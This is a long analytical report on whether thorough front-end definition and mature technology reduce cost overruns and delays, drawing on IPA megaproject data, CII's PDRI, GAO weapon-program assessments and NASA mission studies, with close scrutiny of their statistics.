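The experts who set the PDRI weights ranked project requirements, site information and project strategy highest, ahead of the plant's design. According to Pyrus Suite, this is plausible, since bad engineering rarely ruins a project, but teams quite often design the wrong plant because nobody settled what it was for, or find unexpected ground conditions when they drive the first piles.

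Academic tests of the PDRI have found significantly better outcomes for projects that scored below 200 than for those that scored above it. PDRI scores run from 70 to 1,000, so 200 is 14 percent of the way up the scale. The equivalent point on IPA's scale, which runs from 3 to 12, is 4.26, in the middle of the Best Practical range. This comparison assumes that both scales are evenly spaced, which nobody has shown, so the close match may be partly luck.

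The fact that two scores with different weights agree in direction is still informative. RAND found that changing the site items in its score made very little difference, because companies that did one kind of preparation usually did the others. If that is generally true, almost all reasonable checklists will predict about equally well, and the secrecy of IPA's formula matters less than the secrecy of its data.

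The Construction Industry Institute's later *Assessing the Maturity and Accuracy of Front End Engineering Design* (2018) presents a tool that rates the maturity of early design documents and, using 27 factors, their accuracy. A score for completeness alone would miss a complete set of drawings based on wrong assumptions. Projects that scored high on both maturity and accuracy outperformed projects low on both by 24 percent on cost and 12 percent on changes. Comparing these extremes makes the difference look larger than it would be for typical projects, and it can't show whether maturity or accuracy mattered more.

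### Why most megaprojects fail by IPA's standard

IPA's best-known result is that 65 percent of industrial megaprojects fail. The figure comes from Merrow's 2011 book, which draws on data about 318 projects, according to Sankaran's (2016) review, *Industrial megaprojects*. The projects include oil and gas production, refineries, mines, chemical plants, pipelines and power stations. Merrow left out military and purely public works because projects that have to make a profit have clearer goals to judge them by.

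The thresholds for failure include:

- a final cost more than 25 percent above the amount approved
- a schedule slip of more than 25 percent
- a serious shortfall in production

Merrow defined success slightly differently in an interview with Oil & Gas IQ, an industry outlet. He said a successful project had less than 25 percent real cost growth, slipped by less than a year, and produced more or less as planned. The one-year limit is stricter than a 25 percent limit on schedule slip for projects planned to take more than four years, and looser for shorter ones.

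A project has to pass every test to succeed, so the overall failure rate can be much higher than the failure rate on any single test. If 30 percent of projects missed each of the three targets, and the misses were independent, 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent, would fail. In practice, cost, schedule and production problems often occur together, so the real pattern is different. Still, an overall failure rate of 65 percent does not mean that 65 percent of megaprojects went far over budget.

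Failure also means not delivering what the owner was promised at approval. Most of the failed projects lost money, but some were profitable because the price of their product rose. The projects were very large even by the usual definition of a megaproject. Merrow's cutoff was $1 billion at January 2003 prices, or about $1.7 billion at 2010 prices, although the book's foreword describes it as $1 billion in 2010 dollars. Merrow calls the figure arbitrary, but says outcomes begin to deteriorate sharply around that size.

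Merrow calls virtually all the poor results "self-inflicted wounds" and blames seven mistakes, one of which is skimping on definition. Thorough definition of a megaproject costs 3 to 5 percent of the total, or $60 million to $100 million on a $2 billion project. If the owner then cancels the project, accountants deduct that sum from the year's profit, so managers have a reason to spend less on definition. Merrow answers that owners should know the eventual cost fairly well after spending only about 1 percent, and should cancel then if the project looks too expensive.

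The second edition of *Industrial Megaprojects* (Merrow, 2024) keeps the estimate of 3 to 5 percent and the claim that owners routinely define megaprojects less well than smaller projects. If the largest projects are both the worst defined and the hardest to build, some of the difference in outcomes between well-defined and poorly defined projects may come from size. A fair comparison would match projects of similar size and difficulty.

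### Oil and gas

The 65 percent average combines industries with very different records. In 2003 Merrow reported that about half of offshore oil and gas megaprojects succeeded, roughly the same share as in other industries, while projects costing $300 million to $600 million mostly did well. Merrow repeated the comparison with a much larger sample in *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects* (2012). About 50 percent of megaprojects in other industries still succeeded, even though they had become larger and harder, but only 22 percent of those in oil and gas did.

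The other 78 percent cost an average of 33 percent more than estimated, after adjusting for inflation, and their schedules slipped by 30 percent. They also cost 37 percent more than the industry average for similar projects, so unrealistically low budgets don't fully explain the overruns.

Of the failed projects, 64 percent had serious and lasting production problems in the first two years, which is half of all the oil and gas megaprojects in the sample (0.64 × 0.78 = 0.50). RAND's performance equation did not include definition, so better scope definition might help these owners' output less than their budgets, particularly if they had misjudged what was in the reservoir.

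The less well defined a project was at approval, as measured by its FEL Index, the more its cost grew afterwards. Merrow, however, attributes the industry's poor record to how companies are organized. In many oil companies, specialists in reservoirs, wells and surface equipment work in separate departments, although the projects depend on all of them. Merrow argues that poor integration between such departments makes these projects unusually sensitive to weak preparation, aggressive schedules and changes of leadership.

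A 2014 study of 365 oil and gas megaprojects by the consultancy EY supports IPA's claim that megaprojects often go wrong. CMAA's *What Have We Learned from Megaprojects?*, from an American association of construction managers, reports that 64 percent of the 204 projects with cost data were over budget and 73 percent of the 242 with schedule data were late. The Construction Industry Institute's *Successful Delivery of Mega Projects* adds that costs averaged 59 percent above the original estimates. EY's percentages aren't directly comparable with IPA's, because EY counted any overrun, whereas IPA's threshold is 25 percent. EY's figures also don't cover how well the projects were defined, so they don't test IPA's claim about why megaprojects go wrong.

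### When the project director leaves

Oil and gas megaprojects needed more than good definition to succeed. Among the well-defined ones, nearly two-thirds succeeded if the same director stayed throughout, but fewer than one-third did if the director changed. Those that lost their director did only a little better than the industry's overall success rate of 22 percent.

A change of director can harm a project of this size because the plan leaves out much of what its director knows, such as which supplier is unreliable or why the team rejected a cheaper layout two years earlier. A new director has to learn this while thousands of people are already at work, and may reopen settled decisions.

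But failing projects probably also cause some of the turnover among directors. Another of Merrow's seven mistakes is firing project managers whose projects go over budget, so companies evidently do replace directors because a project is failing. A project that runs two years late also gives its director two more years in which to retire or take another job. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to know when each director left and how the project was doing then. The result also comes from a subgroup of a subgroup, so a few more projects could easily change the exact fractions.

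IPA has since found a similar pattern in a different sample, which Aditya Munshi describes in IPA's June 2025 newsletter (whose lead article is Marton, 2025). Munshi looked at projects with limited resources, such as those that were understaffed, relied mainly on contractors, or had an inexperienced manager and lead engineer. When these projects lost key team members, their cost growth increased by 24 percent and their schedule slip by more than 16 percent. Among adequately staffed projects, turnover went with cost growth of only about 8 percent and no additional slip. Colleagues in a well-staffed team can probably cover for whoever leaves. The difference would be harder to explain if turnover were merely a symptom of a project already in trouble.

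### Projects driven by a deadline

Merrow writes in both editions of *Industrial Megaprojects*, "Schedule pressure dooms more megaprojects than any other single factor." In one example, an oil company's chief executive told investors when a group of deepwater projects would start producing. The company's engineers said it couldn't be done. A vice president nevertheless hired an inexperienced contractor to finish in 70 percent of the usual time at 70 percent of the usual cost. The program went billions of dollars over budget, and its most important project was four years late.

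Deadlines and poor definition are hard to separate because deadlines often cause poor definition. Mishra (2025), in *4 Big Challenges for Project and Engineering Leaders to Solve*, describes how planners of large strategic projects work backward from an end date and at some point have to start building, however much front-end work remains. Mishra, who is IPA's chief executive, also reports that companies now take 15 percent longer than before the pandemic to get projects of the same complexity from scope development to approval, and that the work they present for approval is getting worse. Time spent on the front end is therefore a poor measure of how well a project is defined.

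The most detailed comparison in IPA's recent material covers low-carbon projects, such as plants for biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture. In the same newsletter as Mishra, Paul Barshop compared 12 completed low-carbon projects, approved between 2017 and 2022, with 436 other projects of similar technical complexity built over the same period. The low-carbon projects cost about $100 million on average, and only one was a megaproject.

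| | 12 low-carbon projects | 436 other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average definition at approval | Poor | Fair |
| Planned time for engineering and construction | 14% shorter than the industry average | Average |
| Cost growth | 31% | 0% |
| Schedule slip | 46% | 25% |

Barshop blames government subsidies. Some expired if the plant wasn't finished by a legal deadline, and others went to whoever applied first. Typically the owner approved the project early, and engineers then discovered that it involved more work than anyone had estimated. Barshop says new technology was not the cause. All 12 projects used commercially proven technology, although for half of them it was new to the company, and the project records do not list technical problems as a cause of the overruns.

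On Barshop's figures, the low-carbon projects slipped more than the others because their teams promised shorter schedules, and the two groups took about the same time to build. Barshop's example is a kind of project that normally takes 30 months. A low-carbon team would promise to finish in about 26 months and, with a 46 percent slip, would take nearly 38. The other projects slipped by 25 percent, so one that promised 30 months would also have taken nearly 38. Barshop concludes that the rushed projects finished 7 to 8 months later than average, but this compares their actual time with the original 30 months and leaves out the other projects' slip.

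The rushed owners therefore gained no time in construction, though they may have gained some by approving their projects sooner. Their projects also ran 31 percent over budget, while the other group averaged no cost growth. Data from 12 projects can't show how much of the overrun came from poor definition, because the same projects also had tight deadlines, subsidies, and owners who were often new to the technology.

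### Small projects at existing sites

Most industrial projects replace old equipment, respond to new regulations or add capacity at plants the company already runs. IPA calls these site and sustaining capital projects. The owner already has the land and often knows the process well, so there is less to find out beforehand than for a megaproject. There are also far more of these projects to study.

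Marton examined more than 4,500 projects across several industries. In the last five years, only 13 percent had Good or Best Practical definition when work began and 58 percent were Poor or Inadequate, which leaves 29 percent at Fair. Average definition was between Fair and Poor for four years, then fell well into the Poor band in 2025.

Projects with Good or Best Practical definition were about 15 percent more cost-effective than those rated Poor. They spent 8 to 9 percent of their total cost on definition, roughly 3 percentage points more than the others. Marton presents the extra spending as good value. For a site that spends $200 million on projects, a 15 percent saving would be $30 million.

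Part of the 3-point gap arises because spending on definition is measured as a share of final project cost, so an overrun lowers the percentage. Suppose two owners each spend $0.8 million defining the same project, but one finishes it for $10 million and the other for $11.8 million. Definition is then 8 percent of the first owner's cost and 6.8 percent of the second's, a difference equal to more than a third of the gap. The real difference in effort may therefore be smaller than 3 points. That would make definition look like an even better bargain, or it could mean that something other than the amount spent separates the two groups.

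Marton also found that at the sites in the top fifth for definition, estimators, schedulers and other specialists left at most half as often as at other sites. Project managers there were less likely to be doing several jobs at once and had more freedom to hire help. So these sites would probably build more cheaply even if they did no more front-end work than the others.

Marton also claims that only projects with Good or Best Practical definition have a positive rate of return, and that each band below Good lowers the return by another 2 percentage points. This is harder to interpret. It presumably describes group averages, because if it applied to every project, 87 percent of site projects would lose money. Many of these projects also exist to keep a plant running or compliant with the law, and their return depends heavily on what the accountants assume would have happened without them.

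The larger projects that the 37 companies in IPA's Industry Benchmarking Consortium submit for comparison form a separate sample. IPA regards these companies' project organizations as some of the strongest in industry, but only 16 percent of the projects in the 2025 sample had Best Practical definition at approval. Munshi reports that average definition has stayed in the Fair band for more than a decade, and that the average schedule slip has roughly doubled over two decades, to about 18 percent.

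The score has barely changed, so it can't explain much of that deterioration. Munshi points to execution planning, the weakest of the three components, and to the loss of experienced staff. In 2025 only 45 percent of projects had an owner's construction manager in place at approval. Equipment also takes longer to arrive, 24 months now compared with 18 before the pandemic, according to Mishra. Definition may still help explain which of today's projects go wrong, but slip has grown for other reasons too.

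### How far to trust IPA's evidence

IPA has a commercial interest in these results. It evaluates projects for a fee, licenses its software by the year, and trains clients' staff. Marton's article reports that sites have almost stopped using definition assessment tools, then introduces a new set that IPA is developing. On its FEL Toolbox page, IPA claims that projects using the software have improved cost and schedule performance "by 10% or more", but it gives no comparison group. Companies that buy such software probably differ in other ways from those that don't.

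The findings could still be true. Clients with dozens of projects can compare each score with what happened later, and a score that predicted nothing would be hard to sell for decades. IPA makes this argument itself in *Updated 2024 Edition of Industrial Megaprojects Book by Edward Merrow Now Available* (2024), which describes its work as "continuously validated" by clients who check its predictions against actual results. All four founding members of IPA's consortium, formed in 1992, still belong to it.

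But clients have other reasons to stay. When IPA interviewed its members, some said their chief executive wanted proof that the company's projects were competitive, and others said they wanted a respected outside voice to convince senior management. A score could serve both purposes without being very accurate. If clients have carefully compared predictions with results, they have mostly kept the comparisons private.

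Outsiders can't check several steps in IPA's analysis. Its analysts remove the effect of price increases before calculating cost growth. In the low-carbon comparison, they also adjusted the schedules for the pandemic and supply disruptions. RAND made similar adjustments but published its rules. IPA mostly publishes averages for each band and little about how widely projects vary around them. Marton states that all the root causes and practices in the article are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but with thousands of projects even quite small differences reach that level.

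The sample also includes only companies that chose to work with IPA. If they manage projects better than other companies, the failure rate for megaprojects in general may be higher than 65 percent. The effect of this selection on the link between definition and cost is less clear.

The research on the PDRI is the best available check on IPA's findings. CII promotes its own methods, so it isn't neutral, but it collects its own data, and outsiders can score their own projects with the PDRI and report whatever they find. The PDRI results agree with IPA's on the direction of the effect but don't confirm any of IPA's specific numbers, such as the 15 percent saving at existing sites.

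Such savings also may not come from better definition alone. IPA sells a separate survey of how well project teams function, and it reports that teams rated Good have 35 percent lower costs than those rated Problematic, more than twice the saving it associates with better definition at existing sites. Well-functioning teams also tend to define their projects well, so owners should not expect to get both savings in full.

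CII's newest figures have the same problem. The Construction Industry Institute's *Why Implementation of Best Practices Matter* (2026) analyzes 77 projects and 17 recommended practices, including front-end planning. Projects that applied the practices thoroughly averaged cost growth of −3 percent, and those that didn't averaged +5 percent, a difference of 8 points. Yet the same analysis attributes a 13 percent improvement in cost to risk assessment alone, and up to 18 percent to benchmarking. One practice can hardly improve cost twice as much as all 17 together, so each of these figures must include some of the effect of the other practices, or of the kind of company that adopts them. The effect of front-end planning is especially hard to isolate in this sample because about 88 percent of the projects used it, leaving only about nine that did not.

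## Do programs that start with immature technology do worse?

RAND found that unproven technology made cost estimates less accurate and plants less productive. Since the late 1990s, GAO has separately assessed how mature weapons' technologies were when their programs began. In its comparisons, programs that started with immature technology have done considerably worse than those that started with mature technology, but the samples are small and the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

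### Twenty-three technologies

For its 1999 study, GAO asked managers to rate how mature 23 technologies were when each entered a product program. They used technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9 according to how far a technology has been demonstrated. Nineteen of the technologies belonged to five weapon programs, and the other four to the carmaker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. The scores ranged from 2, for a sensor that existed only in paper studies, to 9, for a submarine periscope that the Navy had already tried at sea.

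Only four of the products had gone far enough to have results.

| Product | TRLs of the technologies studied, at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter (Army) | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon (Army) | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | 8, 8 | None | None |

The scores separate the failures from the successes perfectly, but both failures are Army weapons and both successes are commercial products, so some other difference between the Army and private firms could explain the result. GAO also chose the commercial firms because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and managers scored their technologies after learning which ones had caused trouble. The Defense Department also launched programs at an earlier stage than companies did, when low scores are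 more common.

The Comanche helicopter allows a somewhat fairer comparison, because its five technologies shared a program, customer and budget. The engine and rotor started at TRL 5 and contributed little to the overruns. The integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision sensor started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had passed TRL 5. But GAO attributes the overruns to several causes, including changes in the program's scope, funding and pace.

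### One program that started early and one that waited

The Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT) was a small weapon for attacking armored vehicles up to 500 kilometers away. It would find them by their noise. A contractor proposed the idea in 1985, and the Army launched a program with little or no review by its own research organizations.

At that point the acoustic sensor was at TRL 2. Engineers still had to reduce background noise, develop microphones with enough range, and shrink the whole sensor to fit the weapon. The other four technologies that GAO examined were at TRL 3. The Army had no existing way to do the job, so the program manager couldn't switch to a more proven technology and could only take longer and spend more. The Army didn't build a prototype of the sensor until more than six years after the program began. By December 1998 development costs had grown 88 percent and the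 schedule had slipped 62 percent. Program officials blamed this at least partly on unknowns in the technology.

Some of this risk was avoidable. The original design used a navigation unit that was already in production for other weapons. After the program began, the contractor replaced it with a new quartz-based unit. An Army research center judged that the new unit was not ready, and the program eventually went back to proven technology.

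The Marine Corps faced a similar problem but waited for the technology to mature. It wanted an amphibious vehicle that could cross open ocean at 20 to 25 knots, which required a compact engine producing 2,700 horsepower. In 1991 the Office of Naval Research advised that the engine technology wasn't ready. The Corps postponed the program's launch by four years, to 1995, and naval researchers brought the engine to TRL 6 in the meantime. By early 1999 a prototype had met the size and weight limits, and the program was still within 15 percent of its cost and schedule estimates.

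The four years of waiting don't count as schedule slip, and the money researchers spent on the engine during that time doesn't count as cost growth, because the official schedule started in 1995. Maturing a technology first therefore improves a program's record partly by preventing delays and cost overruns, and partly by moving some of the remaining ones to a period before anyone has promised a date or a price. That period can be long. Ford worked on voice-activated controls for more than ten years before it allowed them into the design of a new Jaguar, which then met all its targets.

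### The three knowledge points

Mature technology doesn't guarantee a good product, so GAO's standard has three parts, called knowledge points. *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* (GAO, 2007) gives each one a measurable test and reports how many programs passed.

| Knowledge point | When a program should reach it | Test | Programs that passed on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: what the customer needs matches what the developer can deliver | Development start | Every critical technology at TRL 7 or higher (6 for satellites) | 16% of 37 |
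| Design: the design is stable and will meet requirements | Critical design review, about halfway through development | At least 90% of engineering drawings complete | 27% of 22 |
| Production: the manufacturer can build the product to cost, schedule and quality targets | Production start | Statistical measurements show that every key manufacturing process stays within its quality limits | None of 20 |

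Only the first test comes early enough to help decide whether to approve a program. The other two come after the program has spent much of its development money. They also depend on the first. For example, engineers can't finish the drawings for the space around a sensor whose size is still changing. Among programs past the decision to start production, a third still had at least one immature technology.

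The first test isn't enough, because demonstrating that an engine produces enough power doesn't show how often the complete vehicle will break down. The amphibious vehicle, which the Marine Corps later renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, had both mature technology and a stable design by 2007. Yet it proved unreliable in tests before production. The Corps delayed production and began changing the design, and the expected cost of each vehicle had risen by about a third since the first full estimate.

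### Cost growth in the two groups

The 2007 assessment also has the most quoted figures on this question, comparing programs whose critical technologies were all mature at development start with programs that had at least one immature technology. The baseline is each program's first full estimate, usually made at development start, and all costs are in 2007 dollars.

| Change since the first full estimate | Mature start | Immature start |
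|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by program size | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
| Total cost per unit, weighted by program size | Less than +1% | +30% |
| Total cost per unit, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Average delay | Less than 1 month | More than 20 months |

GAO's headline figures are weighted averages, which count large programs more heavily, and it gives the simple averages in a footnote. If the cost of a $20 billion program grows by 2 percent and that of a $1 billion program by 30 percent, the weighted average is 3.3 percent and the simple average is 16 percent. The weighted average is the right one for working out how much money the government lost, but the simple average is a better guide to what to expect from a single program.

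The gap in development costs is large under both methods, but the gap in cost per unit shrinks from 30 points to 10 when each program counts equally. Technology maturity seems more closely tied to the cost of developing a weapon than to the cost of each one bought. This makes sense because cost per unit also depends on how many the department buys. For example, it cut its order for the V-22 aircraft from 913 to 458, which spread the development cost over half as many aircraft.

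GAO's assessment doesn't give the number of programs behind each average. Sixteen percent of 37 is about six, so the averages for mature programs probably cover about six programs at most, and a single large program could determine the weighted figure. GAO also doesn't publish the variation within each group, so a reader can't tell whether nearly all the programs that started with immature technology overran or a few large overruns raised the average.

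Differences in the programs' ages could also explain part of the gap. Many of the programs were still running in 2007, and a program two years into development has had little time to overrun. If the programs that started with mature technology were mostly recent, some of their advantage would have faded later. This is plausible because the Defense Department didn't write the knowledge-based approach into its policy until 2003.

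The two groups of programs may also have differed in ambition. A program that puts a new radar on an existing aircraft can easily start with mature technology, while a program to build the first aircraft of its kind often can't. The averages therefore don't show how much the more ambitious program would have saved by waiting for its technology to mature.

The program offices supplied the TRLs, and in most cases GAO did not check them. GAO acknowledges that it was not always possible to reconstruct how mature a technology had been many years earlier. Hindsight may therefore have biased these scores, as it may have biased RAND's ratings.

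The Defense Department's own standard at development start was TRL 6, one level lower, and 32 percent of the programs met it. Their development costs grew by 8.4 percent on average. That group includes the programs at TRL 7 and above, so the programs at TRL 6 must have averaged more than 8.4 percent. Cost growth was therefore higher for the less mature programs, as one would expect if maturity mattered. This makes the result more credible, but it is not independent confirmation, because the same few mature programs are in both averages.

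The assessment's opening letter calls the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable". The data are fairly good evidence that the link is real, but the two averages don't show how closely individual programs follow the pattern, so they can't establish that it is predictable.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside GAO have examined the link more formally. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, start from GAO's claim that low readiness is a main reason military spacecraft are late. They relate schedule slip to the average TRL of the whole spacecraft, and their analysis also suggests that less mature technology goes with longer delays. However, an average can hide a single immature technology that delays the launch. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, later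 examined several of the paper's assertions, including its treatment of schedule risk and its choice of probability distributions.

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, discuss the conflict between the Defense Department's guidance on maturity and GAO's. They note that programs may choose less mature technology to prepare a weapon for future threats or to give it new capabilities, and more mature technology to make delays less likely. Their point about delays agrees with GAO's position. But it also follows that a program may start with immature technology deliberately, and comparing costs and delays leaves out any performance it gained.

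A much larger dataset covers the narrower question of how long technologies take to mature. In the Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics (2026), Kyle Coughlin describes a model that the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization, built from 10,490 completed NASA technology projects. The model treats the time needed to climb each level as a random variable with a long upper tail, meaning that most projects take a moderate time and a few take much longer. It adds up the times for the levels, then multiplies the resulting probability by 0.924, because about 7.5 percent of finished projects had been canceled or had never advanced a level.

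Under the model, a project that plans to go from TRL 2 to TRL 5 in two years has a 41 percent chance of success. It would need 8.5 years of funding to have a 90 percent chance. Much of that difference arises because the model caps the probability of success at 92.4 percent, however long the project runs, so a 90 percent chance requires enough time for nearly all of the slowest successful projects to finish.

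The odds get worse when a product depends on several such technologies. If it needs three, and they progress independently, the chance that all three will be ready in two years is 0.41³, or about 7 percent. BAT depended on five technologies at TRL 2 or 3.

Coughlin tested the model on projects left out of the fitting, and the share that fell within its predicted ranges was within about 10 percent of the expected share. The model works best for technologies that start below TRL 4 and end below TRL 6, because NASA's records contain far fewer projects at the higher levels. It doesn't compare actual durations with promised ones or include cost data, so it can't confirm that immature technology causes overruns. It does support GAO's reason for expecting them, which is that nobody can promise with much confidence when an early technology will be ready.

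### Rapid programs that began with immature technology

Defense programs still start with immature technologies, meaning those at TRL 6 or lower. GAO's July 2026 assessment found that 18 of 40 programs had them when they entered the "middle tier", the Defense Department's five-year acquisition route, between 2018 and 2025. Some of the technologies were at TRL 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 programs were still on the route, and seven of those had not yet brought all their technologies to maturity.

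Since 2018, 11 programs have started without identifying their critical technologies, and some later turned out to have critical technologies that needed more work. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program identified its critical technologies seven years after joining the route, and several were immature.

The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber illustrates the delay that can follow. It left the five-year route, started its next phase of development late, and now expects to deliver a first usable capability 14 years after it began. The F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were all at TRL 7 or higher, reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter the Air Force has flown for decades, so mature technology may not have been the only reason the program was easier.

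These cases are weaker evidence than the 2007 averages because the assessment doesn't compare cost growth between programs that started on this route with mature technology and those that didn't. They show that a short deadline by itself does not make technology mature faster. Under the department's policy, the route is not for programs that focus mainly on developing technology, but mature technology isn't required at the start. GAO recommended that programs on this route begin only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, as it had broadly agreed with similar advice in 1999.

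### A smaller first product

In 1999 GAO wanted a program to match its technology to its requirements and then commit to a cost, a schedule and a level of performance. In 2026 it also criticized programs that fix all of these before design begins, because a weapon that takes a decade to build may be obsolete on delivery. The average major program now takes more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability.

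GAO wants programs to start with a minimum viable product, the smallest set of capabilities that users would find worth having. Engineers design it, test it in models and prototypes, show it to users and revise it. Later versions add capabilities once the first is in service. Requirements can change, and managers repeatedly ask whether the next round is worth the money. Of 48 programs that GAO questioned, 16 were building or planning a first product that fully met GAO's criteria.

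The companies that GAO cites as models include only technologies that will be at about TRL 7 when product development begins. If a technology isn't ready, they leave it out of the first version and add it later.

The Navy had already done this in the 1990s with its Virginia-class submarines. It wanted a new rubber-based system for ejecting torpedoes, but the rubber failed endurance tests. The Navy put an older submarine's system in the first boats, accepting slightly more weight and cost, and planned to introduce the new one on the fourth. It could do this because the requirement was flexible. Officials on the Comanche program refused to relax their requirements and, by their own account, "would not take no for an answer" from a worried program manager.

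GAO therefore now thinks that a program can reasonably leave much of the eventual product undecided, but it still expects proof that the technologies in the first version work. This matters for the wider case for front-end definition, because a high score on a checklist usually requires a nearly complete design.

GAO drew the evidence for this newer advice from 14 companies that it chose for their rankings, awards, innovation and financial success. Less successful companies may also build small first products and revise them, and a study of only successful companies can't show how often that approach fails.

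### Keeping research out of the project

GAO's most consistent advice since 1999 has been to develop technology before managers commit to a project's cost and date, and separately from that project. Researchers in a laboratory expect some tests to fail and use the failures to decide what to try next, but a failed test in a weapon program threatens the schedule, and a manager who asks for another year may lose the next phase's funding. Delay is also more expensive in a program because a large engineering team is waiting for the result. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development costs about a tenth as much as solving it afterwards, although that is an estimate and not a measured result.

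The Defense Department often fails to separate technology development from weapon programs, and money is much of the reason. In the late 1990s, its laboratories had about $8 billion a year for several thousand projects, while a single weapon program could receive more than $1 billion in a year. The Air Force first planned its airborne laser as a research project, with one demonstration aircraft and no fixed requirements, but the project would have cost $800 million and taken a large share of the service's research budget. In 1996 the Air Force turned it into a weapon program to attract the funding, although its two main technologies were at TRL 3 and 4. The program got the money, but its former manager said that the work then focused less on the basic technical problems and more on meeting every user requirement.

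Separate research still needs money and some structure. At Ford, researchers and the team designing the car signed an agreement that set targets for a technology's performance, cost, quality and weight, but only after a prototype had shown that the idea worked. Missing the deadline for those targets delayed the feature without delaying the car. The car team could also reject a technology. It turned down a night-vision system because it cost too much, even though researchers had brought it to TRL 8.

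*The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2019), a plan for a large space telescope, lists the tasks needed to bring every technology to TRL 6, estimates their cost and duration, and adds 30 percent to the budget and 15 weeks of spare time per year. It still calls technology development "open-ended" by nature, and recommends postponing even Phase A, the first formal phase of a NASA project, until every technology has reached TRL 6, however long that takes.

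GAO thus recommends keeping research out of the project rather than making it follow a project's plan. A laboratory can have a budget, a list of tasks and a clear test of success without promising a date for meeting it. GAO's evidence also doesn't show which laboratory work will succeed. Its 1999 sample consisted of technologies that someone had put, or tried to put, into a product program, so it left out ideas that researchers had abandoned earlier. The results show that projects do better when they wait until a technology works, but they can't show whether better planning would have made more technologies work.

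## What do NASA's project studies show?

NASA records what it spends before it approves a mission, so analysts can use that spending to test whether front-end definition predicts success. Among programs from the 1970s and 1980s, those that spent a larger share on definition had smaller cost overruns. Studies of later missions found no such correlation, but they measured cost growth from an earlier starting point, which may explain part of the difference.

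### Werner Gruhl's chart

In 1992 Werner Gruhl of the NASA Comptroller's office presented a chart of 32 major programs, including the Voyager probes, the Hubble telescope and the Space Shuttle. Honour (2004), in *Understanding the Value of Systems Engineering*, reproduces the chart with the formula for each axis:

definition percent = definition spending / (target + definition spending)

program overrun = (actual + definition spending) / (target + definition spending)

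Definition spending is what NASA spent in Phases A and B, before approval. The target and actual cost evidently cover only the work after approval, since the formulas add definition spending separately. As printed, the second formula gives 100 percent rather than zero for a program that exactly meets its target. Honour reads the plotted points as overruns, so Gruhl presumably subtracted 100 percent before plotting them.

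Programs that spent a larger share on definition overran less, with an R-squared of 0.52. If the trend line is straight, the correlation is about −0.72, and knowing a program's definition percentage cuts the typical error in predicting its overrun by about 31 percent. Most of the programs spent less than 10 percent on definition, and most overran by well over 40 percent. Honour reads the trend line as suggesting that the best share is about 15 percent, but few programs spent that much, so this figure is less certain than the overall downward trend.

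Three names appear twice on the chart with different years. The Gamma Ray Observatory, for example, appears as both GRO76 and GRO82, although NASA built only one. If each pair represents two budgets for the same program, the chart covers 29 separate programs.

The common advice to spend 10 to 15 percent on definition draws on this chart, but other recommendations are lower. Don Hearth, a former director of NASA's Langley Research Center, had earlier compared spending on Phase B with how well uncrewed programs kept to the cost, schedule and performance set at the end of that phase. Hodge reports in *The Importance of Cost Considerations in the Systems Engineering Process* that the most successful programs spent 5 to 10 percent of their total cost on Phase B. Davies reproduces Gruhl's chart in lecture slides but recommends spending about 8 percent before a company signs the main contract.

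Some later accounts also describe the chart as measuring something else. SEBoK's *Economic Value of Systems Engineering*, part of an online handbook, describes it as showing investment in systems engineering, the work of making a system's parts function together. Honour points out that this investment differs from spending in Phases A and B, and that the chart only loosely supports claims about systems engineering.

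### Can an overrun create the pattern by itself?

A chart like Gruhl's could slope downward even if definition had no effect. Suppose three projects each have a total estimate of 100, including 10 for definition, and end up costing 110, 150 and 200.

| Final cost | Cost growth | Definition as a share of final cost | Definition as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
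| 150 | 50% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 200 | 100% | 5.0% | 10% |

Gruhl divided definition spending by the estimate, meaning the target plus definition spending, so all three projects would sit at 10 percent on the chart regardless of their overruns. The objection would apply if he had divided by final cost, which would make the project with the worst overrun look the least defined even though all three spent the same amount on definition.

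Unrealistically low targets would tend to make Gruhl's chart slope upward, because the target is in the denominator of both the definition percentage and the overrun. For example, if a program spends 10 on definition and 140 on everything else, a realistic target of 140 gives a definition percentage of 6.7 and no overrun. A target of 90 gives a definition percentage of 10 and an overrun of 50 percent. Gruhl found a downward slope. Including definition spending in the overrun formula does lower the overruns of programs that spent more on it, but usually by only a few percentage points.

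The objection does apply to a similar chart, from Honour's survey of industry, that Mink (2006) shows alongside Gruhl's in *The Value of Systems Engineering*. It plots systems engineering cost as a share of the project's actual cost against the ratio of actual to planned cost, so the three projects above would form a downward slope on it. It also multiplies the spending by a subjective rating of the engineering's quality, and people may give a low rating because the project went badly. Hodge doesn't say whether Hearth's percentages refer to estimated or actual cost, so the same objection may apply to them.

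Gruhl found a fairly strong correlation that simple arithmetic doesn't explain. But he measured spending, whereas RAND and IPA scored the work that planners had completed. A team can spend heavily on Phase B without fully defining its main instrument.

### Forty later missions

Bitten, Emmons and Freaner, in *Using Historical NASA Cost and Schedule Growth*, examined 40 science missions, most of them started in the 1990s. They compared each mission's first project budget with its final development cost, without adjusting for inflation. Costs grew by 27 percent on average, but the median was only 16 percent, because a few missions had much larger overruns than the rest. Results ranged from a saving of 21 percent to an overrun of 150 percent. The average launch was about a year late.

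The team sorted the causes into those a project could control and those it couldn't.

| Source of growth | Missions | Average cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only, such as an instrument that failed its tests | 23 | 32% for all 27 missions with internal growth |
| External only, such as a rocket that wasn't ready | 8 | 22% for all 12 missions with external growth |
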